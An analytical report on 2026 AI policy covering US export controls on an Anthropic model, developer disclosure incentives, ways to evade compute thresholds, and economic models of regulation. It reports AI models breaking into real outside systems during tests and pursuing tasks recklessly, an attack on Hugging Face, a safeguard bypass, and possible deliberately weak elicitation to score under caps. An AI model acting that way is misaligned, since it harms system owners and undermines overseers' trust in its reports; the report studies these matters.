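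Anthropic's models were unavailable for about two and a half weeks, not much longer than OpenAI's delay. But Anthropic had to withdraw a product from existing customers with almost no warning, while OpenAI could plan. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release, as Mondaq points out, and it had let officials help test the safeguards. If other developers concluded that it helps to show a model to the government first, that lesson would be incomplete.

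### A framework that companies could read but not copy

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time in early August but decided not to publish it. They showed the final version to selected companies at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely on memory.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the document, citing people briefed on it. The document covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, a model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), another source summed up the definition as the government telling companies they would know a frontier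 model when they were making one.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models for review as close as possible to public release. This spares the government from testing models that will soon change, but officials learn about problems late. The break-ins of that summer happened while companies were still testing their models, before such a review would begin. The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

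On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires even less. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It recommends four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The auditor and the internal team report to that committee, not to the government.

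In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt these controls. They say they "will" only meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. A developer risks nothing under the Accord whether it reports a bad result or conceals it.

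### Was the government right to act this way?

The government had a serious security argument. The Commerce Department said it was concerned that the models could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds much of the legal reasoning novel, but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this concern a factual basis. Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system. If a dangerous bypass exists, attackers can use it immediately, while Congress would need months or years to legislate. The break-ins that developers disclosed later that summer strengthened the general case for caution, though they don't show that the Fable 5 bypass was dangerous.

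Keeping the threshold secret also prevents developers from aiming just below it. Many of Cardella and Depew's envelope stuffers, who knew their limit, stopped at or just below it. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that because the test is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by going to the government. Secrecy can therefore give the government information that it would not get with a published threshold.

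It also leaves companies, especially smaller ones, unable to plan. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the framework included or who the trusted partners were. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Critics object most strongly to how much discretion the president has. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in, or give one political party early access before an election. He does not allege that either has happened. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for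 Congress to overrule the decision.

The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the order.

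Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the government never explained why it had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a link to the dispute with the Defense Department. Even if it is wrong, this suspicion matters for disclosure, because a developer that thinks officials are reacting to its politics rather than its results has more to gain from winning their goodwill than from scoring lower on a test.

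### Did the June order teach developers to keep quiet?

Anthropic's April disclosure may well have made the June order more likely. In a hypothetical example, officials restrict a model if they see at least a 10% chance that the public can use it for serious attacks. After a reported bypass, they put the chance that its safeguards have failed at 20%. If the developer has made them 90% sure that the model is exceptionally good at hacking, the combined risk is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, and they restrict it. If the developer had not disclosed this ability and they were only 30% sure of it, the risk would be 6% and they would wait.

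The real case resembles the first half of this example. Ordinary models could do everything in the Amazon demonstration, so officials probably found it alarming because of what they already believed about Mythos. But the report came from a company that had Fable 5 and wanted to test it. Anthropic could have prevented that report only by not releasing the model or by making its safeguards harder to bypass.

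Developers did not go quiet afterwards. Some of their later disclosures tell us more than others, because some would have come out anyway:

| Disclosure | Who might have revealed it otherwise? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI compares GPT-5.6's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities to that of Mythos Preview (26 June) | Customers and outside testers |
| Anthropic publishes attacks on two encryption methods (28 July) | Possibly nobody |
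| Anthropic reports four break-ins by its models during tests (30 July to 9 September) | The owners of the systems, if they noticed |
| OpenAI admits that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face (26 August) | Outside investigators |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk (by September) | Government testers |

OpenAI made the first of these disclosures two weeks after the June order. It announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as much output. OpenAI probably would not have compared its model to the one that had alarmed the government if it had learned to hide its hacking results.

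The encryption attacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic could easily have kept them to itself. Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) four weeks after the controls ended. Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, though, so Anthropic had little reason to fear that publishing them would lead to new rules.

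Anthropic's reports of break-ins by its models were more damaging. The models had entered real outside systems after a configuration error connected their test environment to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), also hurt the company.

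### Looking for a developer that held back

The best place to look for holding back in tests is near a risk threshold. OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete attack on its own "under the conditions tested". A regulator should be wary of such a result, because weak elicitation (testing that fails to draw out a model's full abilities) could also produce it.

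By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, although it knew that the government was restricting models on cyber grounds. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

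There is one report of a company ignoring bad news. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu notes. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, so the warnings probably came before the June order. The report raises doubts about how OpenAI handles such warnings, but it is weak evidence of how the company responded to the government.

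No source shows a developer weakening a test or hiding a result because of what happened to Anthropic, but a developer that did so successfully would leave no evidence. Counting disclosures wouldn't reveal whether developers were hiding results either, because the models were improving quickly and there was more to disclose. If a company published 8 of 10 alarming findings in the spring and 15 of 30 in the autumn, its disclosures would nearly double while the share it published fell from 80% to 50%.

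These events also lack a comparison group. Every leading American developer saw the same order on the same day, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many ways to show what a company like OpenAI would have published in June without export controls. This one episode therefore cannot establish whether tighter control increased disclosure or had no effect. It does show that the ratchet effect was not strong enough to silence these companies within six months.

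### The cryptography findings

The December case is closer to the theory than the June order because the government was reacting to something developers had told it. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. In a second statement, issued with two other agencies, it said that AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, as Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports.

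The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, or to do it only in small teams that coordinated with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. From the companies' point of view, they had reported a problem and the government responded by asking them to limit the research that led them to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both companies had promptly told the government. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened the security of their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop the models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar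 discoveries," they wrote, as quoted in Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*.

OpenAI may have changed its research anyway. IRIB News (2026), the news agency of Iran's state broadcaster, reports that OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that might break encryption and concentrated that work in smaller groups. The agency relies on American and British newspapers and is a weak source here. If the report is right, OpenAI accepted the milder half of the NSA's request, which would be consistent with a statement that rejects slowing down.

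Security explains well why the companies did not publish their methods. Anthropic had published its July attacks, and at the end of November it released papers on lattice cryptography, a newer family of encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Those findings posed no practical threat to current systems. Anthropic withheld its methods only when the weaknesses affected encryption that people rely on, and it told the government about those weaknesses. A company that feared stricter rules would have hidden them from the government above all.

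The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, which is harder to explain. The dates could help a rival or a foreign government guess which model made the discoveries and how much work they took, but they would also let outsiders check how promptly the companies reported the discoveries.

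Both companies had found weaknesses, so neither could have counted on keeping them secret. If one had stayed silent, the other might have told the government first, and the first company would then have had to explain its silence. For a similar reason, two competing firms in Puller's model cannot safely avoid innovating. The result might be different if only one company were far enough ahead to find such weaknesses.

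### Why did they keep reporting?

Claiming that a model is powerful is good for business. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public, and a model the government considers too powerful to export is an impressive product. This helps explain the publicity for Mythos and GPT-5.6, but not why companies reported that their models had broken into other people's systems.

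Concern for its reputation better explains why Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. A victim or an employee might have exposed them, and a company looks worse when others reveal its mistakes. Anthropic presents itself as the developer that takes risks seriously, so it would lose more than most if it were caught hiding one. It may also have reported the break-ins because it thought others needed to know. These motives are hard to separate, because a company that cares about safety would publish much the same report as one that wants to appear to care.

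Legal requirements partly explain some disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. US state laws did not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, according to Axios, and Congress had passed no law on reporting incidents. The EU requirement does not explain why companies told the public, since it only obliges them to inform officials. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. A company that omits a serious known risk from such a document exposes itself to lawsuits.

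Fear of sanctions probably mattered more after June than before. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. The use of those tools can cost a company far more than a fine. A company that earned $50 million a day from its leading model would lose $900 million if it had to withdraw the model for 18 days, which is 900 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Reddy cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that leading developers would probably join the voluntary framework, if only to prevent more intrusive regulation later.

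A penalty for concealment encourages disclosure only if revealing a model does not bring the same penalty. The June order met that condition poorly, since Anthropic lost its models even though it had cooperated. The terms of 30 June met it better, because Anthropic could keep selling Fable 5 as long as it reported problems and dealt with them. But those terms give a company no reason to tell anyone except the government.

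## Do tighter requirements slow capability work or move it elsewhere?

A developer that faces a stricter requirement can slow its research, release its models later, keep its strongest models for its own use, or get capability from sources the rule does not count. Only slower research holds back what AI can do, but the other responses can also look like slower progress to someone who sees only public models or official compute figures.

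The developer's choice depends largely on what the rule covers:

| What the rule covers | What it leaves untouched | Response it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Use inside the company | Later release and more internal use |
| Training compute | Other sources of capability | Work redirected to those sources |
| Companies that adapt a model | The general model underneath | Safety work left to the adapting companies |
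| Development and internal use | Little, if the regulator can see inside | Slower research, or a move abroad |

### Work that stays inside the company

A rule on release takes effect only when a model reaches customers. Until then, the developer can use the model for its own research, including work on the next model. A two-month review therefore costs the company two months of sales, but the company can use the model during that time to write code for its successor.

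OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The US government had delayed GPT-5.6 during this period, and internal use kept growing. Better agents would have attracted more use anyway, so the growth doesn't show that the delay pushed work inside the company.

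METR's study of Anthropic provides similar evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to its use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. A rule that counts only training compute would miss most of such an acceleration. METR also estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7-fold figure in Anthropic's latest system card, because it included unreleased models.

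The June 2026 export controls went further than an ordinary release rule because they also kept Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use but doesn't limit that use. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get access only if company policy allows it.

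OpenAI wants a law that makes AI companies track and publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. Such a law would make internal work more visible. But if regulators responded to high figures by restricting internal use of AI, companies would have a reason to measure the speedup less thoroughly.

### Why compute is easy to check but imperfect

Training compute tends to rise with capability, and outsiders can verify it early in a model's development. A large training run leaves invoices, electricity bills and cloud records, so an auditor can check the developer's figure without testing the model.

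The figure is less useful if the developer can get the same capability with less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several ways to do this:

| Technique | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains an existing model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
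| Reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from one that is already trained | Up to 10 times less training compute |
| Expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20 to 76% less training compute |
| More computation at the time of use | The finished model works longer on each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer |

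These are rough estimates, because most come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

If a law doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts toward a compute threshold, developers could use it to avoid the threshold. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later add 4 × 10^24 of general training. Each amount is below the EU's threshold, but together they exceed it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which makes this harder than it was under the American executive order of 2023. Pistillo and Villalobos find the Act less clear about reusing a model that is itself below the threshold. If reuse reduced the required computation tenfold, a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10^24.

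A developer pays for training once but pays for computation at the time of use with every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent, a thousandfold increase in computation raises the cost to $10. That is far too much for a free chatbot, but very little for a company automating its research or a criminal attacking a bank. A developer can therefore replace training with longer computation most easily when the tasks are few and valuable, as they often are in internal work.

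All of these techniques also have ordinary commercial uses. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, for instance, so a developer that uses it isn't necessarily avoiding a rule.

OpenAI has proposed another measure that would miss much of this work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved and suggested using this to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. A limit on perplexity alone would give developers a reason to move effort into later stages.

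### Seven principles for counting

Developers can also stay below a threshold by choosing what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles to prevent this:

1. Count all the money and computation that the developer spends on a model's development, including abandoned versions and models built to train it.
2. Leave out the cost of existing open models and data that the developer got for free.
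3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

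Casper and colleagues' main example of undercounting is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The company left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 had partly learned from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended counting only the full training run and excluding discarded versions. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers leave out a substantial part of their work.

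The third principle matters most for disclosure. If compute used for safety tests counted towards the threshold, a developer close to the limit would have an incentive to test less. But with an exemption, companies would have an incentive to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so Casper and colleagues want a justification that auditors can examine.

The second principle has a similar weakness. A developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, such as in the six months before a project began. They treat formal partners as one developer, but two companies with only an informal agreement might still be able to divide a project between them.

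Separate triggers would also cover some smaller firms that Anthropic's combined test would exempt, because high compute alone would be enough. This would make the rule harder to avoid, but it would also burden small companies, which Andreessen Horowitz objects to.

### Would models cluster just below a threshold?

If developers cut back on training to stay under a compute threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above. A researcher could test for this by using models well away from the threshold to estimate how many would normally fall on each side, then comparing that estimate with the actual counts.

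Suppose 15 models used between half and twice the EU's compute threshold, and that without a rule each would be equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of 12 or more falling below the threshold without a rule would be about 2%. A researcher who found that many below it should repeat the test at a compute level where no rule applies, and on models from before legislators proposed the threshold. If the same pattern appeared there, the rule would be a poor explanation for it.

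Errors in the data could hide real clustering just below the threshold. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Published figures could instead show clustering that isn't real, because a developer may get just under the limit by counting compute narrowly.

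Capability scores can help show whether developers trained smaller models or only reported less compute. If models just below the threshold are about as capable as expected for their reported compute, the developers probably did use less. If the models are much more capable than that, undercounting or distillation is more likely.

Neither Casper and colleagues nor Pistillo and Villalobos ran such a test. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a December 2024 count that found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to exceed 10^26. That count shows where the largest models were, but not whether developers had kept others just below a limit. Clustering is therefore only a prediction for AI models, supported by experiments like the one with envelope stuffers.

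Clustering just below the threshold is most likely among smaller developers. A developer that planned a model at 1.2 times the threshold could avoid the rule by cutting its training compute by a sixth, while a leading laboratory might have to cut most of its compute.

### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

Work can also move from one company to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The general developer first brings the model to a safety level x. The specialist then raises it to a final level y, and the two share the revenue, which in this example equals y. If the general developer's share is s, the payoffs are

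general developer: sy − x²

specialist: (1 − s)y − (y − x)².

Each company's costs rise with the square of the work it does, so dividing the work costs less than leaving it all to one company. Without regulation, the general developer contributes s/2 and the specialist adds (1 − s)/2, so the final safety level is 0.5 for any s.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the general developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 even without help. If the two split revenue evenly, the general developer does best by doing no safety work. It earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, while the specialist does all of the safety work and earns almost nothing.

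In the paper's own example, the companies first agree on the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. The general developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue and does half of the work, because the specialist would otherwise walk away. The third column below follows from the paper's formulas, and the last shows what happens if the regulator also sets a minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and raises the specialist's to 1:

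| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49, even split | Specialist must reach 0.49, new split | Rules for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work by general developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| Safety work by specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |
| General developer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25 |

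A safety requirement for the specialist backfires if it is lower than the level the companies would have reached without it, and if the general developer earns more when the specialist only just complies than it did before the rule. If the companies split revenue evenly, this happens at any required level between 0.375 and 0.5. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety from 0.5 to 0.38, or by almost a quarter, so the damage can be much larger than in the paper's example. The paper proves that some such range exists whenever both companies get part of the revenue.

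This result is a problem for Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to regulate harmful uses instead of model development. It is less of a problem for the EU's AI Act, which also puts duties on developers of general models. In practice, a general developer has many customers, and those outside the regulated industry may still pay it for safety. The result also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly. If it can't, the specialist may only appear to meet the requirement, and the product could be less safe still.

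### Has progress slowed since June?

Measured capability growth has not slowed. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Part of that difference may come from changes in METR's test tasks. The older set gave 165 days for the same period, so changing the tasks moved the estimate by a fifth, more than the apparent acceleration between January and November. METR had changed its tasks again by November.

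A fixed delay in releasing models would not change the doubling time. If every developer released each model 30 days later, public models would always be 30 days behind where they would otherwise have been. At the November pace, the tasks they could complete would be about 17% shorter, but the length of those tasks would still double every 3.6 months.

The estimate also mainly covers work whose answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, while the best public models completed half of METR's new tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours.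 Regulation could slow progress on either easily checked tasks or real research without affecting the other.

Release dates show no obvious pause either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 about four months later, according to Lee. After the delay to GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, the company had a model strong enough for its "Critical" rating by September and released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5 in June, and Zvi dates the system card for its Opus 5.5 to about the end of September. These are only some of the companies' models, and a new version number can mark a large or small improvement. Developers may also have started training the autumn models before the June order, in which case any effect on research would appear later.

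### What did the developers mean by slowing down?

The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly backed the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for on 12 September. Amodei had rejected the idea in 2023, when he thought models were too weak for it to make sense. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if companies use the time to make models safer.

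Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to secure their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Singh (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the remaining steps depend on cooperation among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. METR found that in October, the month after the announcement, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

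It is hard to treat these calls as a response to regulation. The export controls came on 12 June, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that in early June Anthropic had already called for development to be slowed or suspended. In September, Amodei also gave other reasons, mainly AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

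The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. Some of the increase came from researchers who moved from other work, but some was from new staff, so it doesn't show that capability research shrank.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of tighter government control. Within a few months, developers faced new restrictions, serious incidents and pressure from their own employees, while better AI tools were speeding up their research. Suppose the tools alone would have reduced the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3, but regulation lengthened it to 3.6. Progress would still have accelerated, so an observer might conclude that regulation had no effect, although it had reduced the number of doublings per year from 4 to about 3.3.

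A better test would follow the same companies' public and internal models over time. If a release rule only delays products, internal models should keep improving while the gap between them and public models grows. If the rule slows research, internal models should improve more slowly. METR's redacted study of Anthropic used some of the necessary data.

### Why holding back may cost too much

A developer that slows its research while its competitors carry on can lose its lead quickly. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a company that stops improving its models for that long falls behind by a factor of two. A company four months ahead of its closest competitor would lose its whole lead in a four-month pause.

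The other responses set a developer back less than slowing down does. Releasing a model later gives up some revenue but lets research continue. Using it internally can strengthen the company's position, and shifting work to distillation or longer computation may be only a small setback if the company already planned to use those methods. Strong competition therefore makes developers less likely to slow down and more likely to choose one of these alternatives.

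If a rule binds every competitor, no company loses ground to the others by obeying it. But an American rule on development doesn't bind laboratories in China. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that American developers face stiff Chinese competition, and that antitrust authorities and investors may also object to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, urges slower development but also argues that not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

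Developers have an interest in this argument because it favours lighter rules at home. Its strength depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and on what China's government does. According to Zvi, the analyst Dan Wang expects a Chinese crackdown on AI, and strict limits there would let American companies slow down with less risk of being overtaken. Even without such limits, a company with an eight-month lead could spend two months on safety and stay ahead, as long as its competitors did not speed up.

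## How can a regulator revise its rules without discouraging disclosure?

Developers have a reason to show a regulator less if it reacts freely to their results, but a regulator that promises not to react cannot respond to a new danger. Most attempts to solve this problem let the regulator change its rules but limit when it can do so, which evidence it can use, or how soon a change takes effect.

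Such a limit helps only if developers believe the regulator will keep to it. They have good reason to believe this if the rule is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to follow it when it is time to apply it. The promise in the earlier licensing example was not time-consistent, because a regulator that learned of a dangerous model would want to act.

### Freedom up to a hard limit

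A regulator can choose a rule that works even if developers disclose nothing. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a developer that gradually scales up a technology, for instance by training larger models. The technology may prove beneficial or harmful, and steps can't be undone. The developer privately learns about the harms along the way and can stop at any time. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, if anything, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn.

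Under that rule, a developer pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing extra to scale up further, but it may not exceed a set quota.

An invented example shows why. If the technology is safe, the next step is worth 10 both to the developer and to society as a whole. If the technology is harmful, the developer loses 20 and society loses 90.

| Developer's confidence that the technology is safe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
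|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | −30 |
| 80% | 4 | −10 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 5 |

The developer takes the step if it is more than 67% confident, but the regulator would want 90%. Any news bad enough to stop the developer would also stop the regulator, so below the quota the regulator can leave the decision to the developer. Taxing each step could prevent steps that would benefit society. For example, a tax of 8 would stop a developer that is 92% confident. A tax of exactly 7 would align the developer's threshold with the regulator's, but the regulator could set it only if it knew what both the developer and society stand to lose.

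The quota protects society from the developer in the middle row, which is confident enough to continue but less confident than the regulator would require. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. Weak optimism can last a long time if the possible harms are rare and extreme, because each step that passes without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take another. They show that society's losses can then grow without limit, even if the regulator taxes every step at the same rate.

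The regulator cannot solve this by asking developers how confident they are, because those who are 80% confident would claim to be 95% confident. The quota therefore has to stop both groups, so society loses some worthwhile progress. But developers gain nothing by hiding what they have learned, since the quota doesn't depend on it.

If the regulator also learns over time, the best rule is a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs but not with the developer's private ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products under supervision without meeting all the usual requirements. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

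### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds a second way to learn. Some dangers appear only when a developer scales a technology up, while others take time to emerge at any scale. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and knew only what it knows now.

A regulator might, for example, allow models trained with up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP this year. It would then raise the cap to 6 × 10^26 if outside tests and the year's incidents were reassuring, and leave it unchanged if they were alarming. A developer that privately discovers a danger can stop earlier.

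Their first theorem is that no other rule can guarantee society a better result, however the developer learns and however much its interests differ from society's (as long as it is the more willing of the two to take risks). The argument has two halves:

1. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator could do no better than to steer the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that.
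2. The speed limit never does worse than that. A developer that goes as fast as the cap allows follows the path that the regulator would have chosen. A developer that goes slower has a reason, such as bad news or a wish to wait for more evidence before an irreversible step. Because it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, a reason that is strong enough for the developer is strong enough for the regulator.

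The second theorem is about time consistency, which a rule can lack for three reasons. The developer may stop or carry on just to influence the next version of the rule, much as a Soviet manager did by producing less. The regulator may have chosen the rule to guard against possibilities it has since ruled out. Or the technology may have advanced so far that the regulator no longer has a reason to follow through.

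Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the plain speed limit avoids all three problems. Any other rule with that guarantee must set the same cap and let developers go right up to it. It can differ only in what it charges or pays them along the way, for example by paying a bonus for approaching the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel such a bonus, because without it a developer with bad news would stop sooner. Working backward from the last period, Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out every alternative of this kind.

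A regulator can partly resolve the dilemma by announcing in advance how it will use new evidence, rather than promising to ignore it. When the evidence arrives, the regulator has no reason to depart from that plan.

### What the regulator must be able to see

In both models, the developer can hide what it has learned but not how far it has taken the technology. The regulator observes that level and can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how it would do so, where the limits should be, and who should set them.

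For AI, the level of the technology is itself uncertain. A cap on training compute is fairly easy to enforce, but a developer can get around it through distillation or by letting a model work longer on each answer. A cap on capability would cover those methods, but it needs a more reliable measure than today's time horizons. A developer could also deliberately score below a capability cap by putting little effort into elicitation.

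The models also assume that developers cannot distort the regulator's information. In practice, AI regulators get much of their information from developers. If a regulator raised the cap after reassuring reports and froze it after alarming ones, developers would have a reason to make their reports reassuring. The theorems are therefore most useful to a regulator with evidence that developers do not control, such as outside tests and incidents reported by victims.

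Regulators may not know which systems to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that developers use only internally. To show that a law covers such a model, a regulator needs facts such as its training compute, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by requiring reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it. California's SB 53 makes large developers give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Neither measure shows a regulator what normal internal operations look like, which it would have to know to recognise unusual ones.

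These theoretical models also assume that nobody can undo a step, which is only partly true of AI. Under that assumption, bad news stops the cap from rising but never lowers it. A developer cannot forget how to build an AI model, but a government can take it off the market, as the US government did with Fable 5. A developer that could lose a product already on sale has more reason to hide alarming news than the developer in the theoretical models.

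### When one broken promise alarms every developer

A regulator may also keep its promises because it would lose too much by breaking them. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) study an employer with a very large number of workers, some of whom can work at low cost. The employer can commit only to the current period's contract, but all the workers can see if it breaks a promise to any of them. If it does, those who have not yet revealed their low costs never do, so the employer cannot exploit one worker without losing information about the rest.

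When this threat is strong enough, low-cost workers come forward a few at a time until all of them have. Disclosure has to be gradual because the employer keeps its promises only while it has more to learn.

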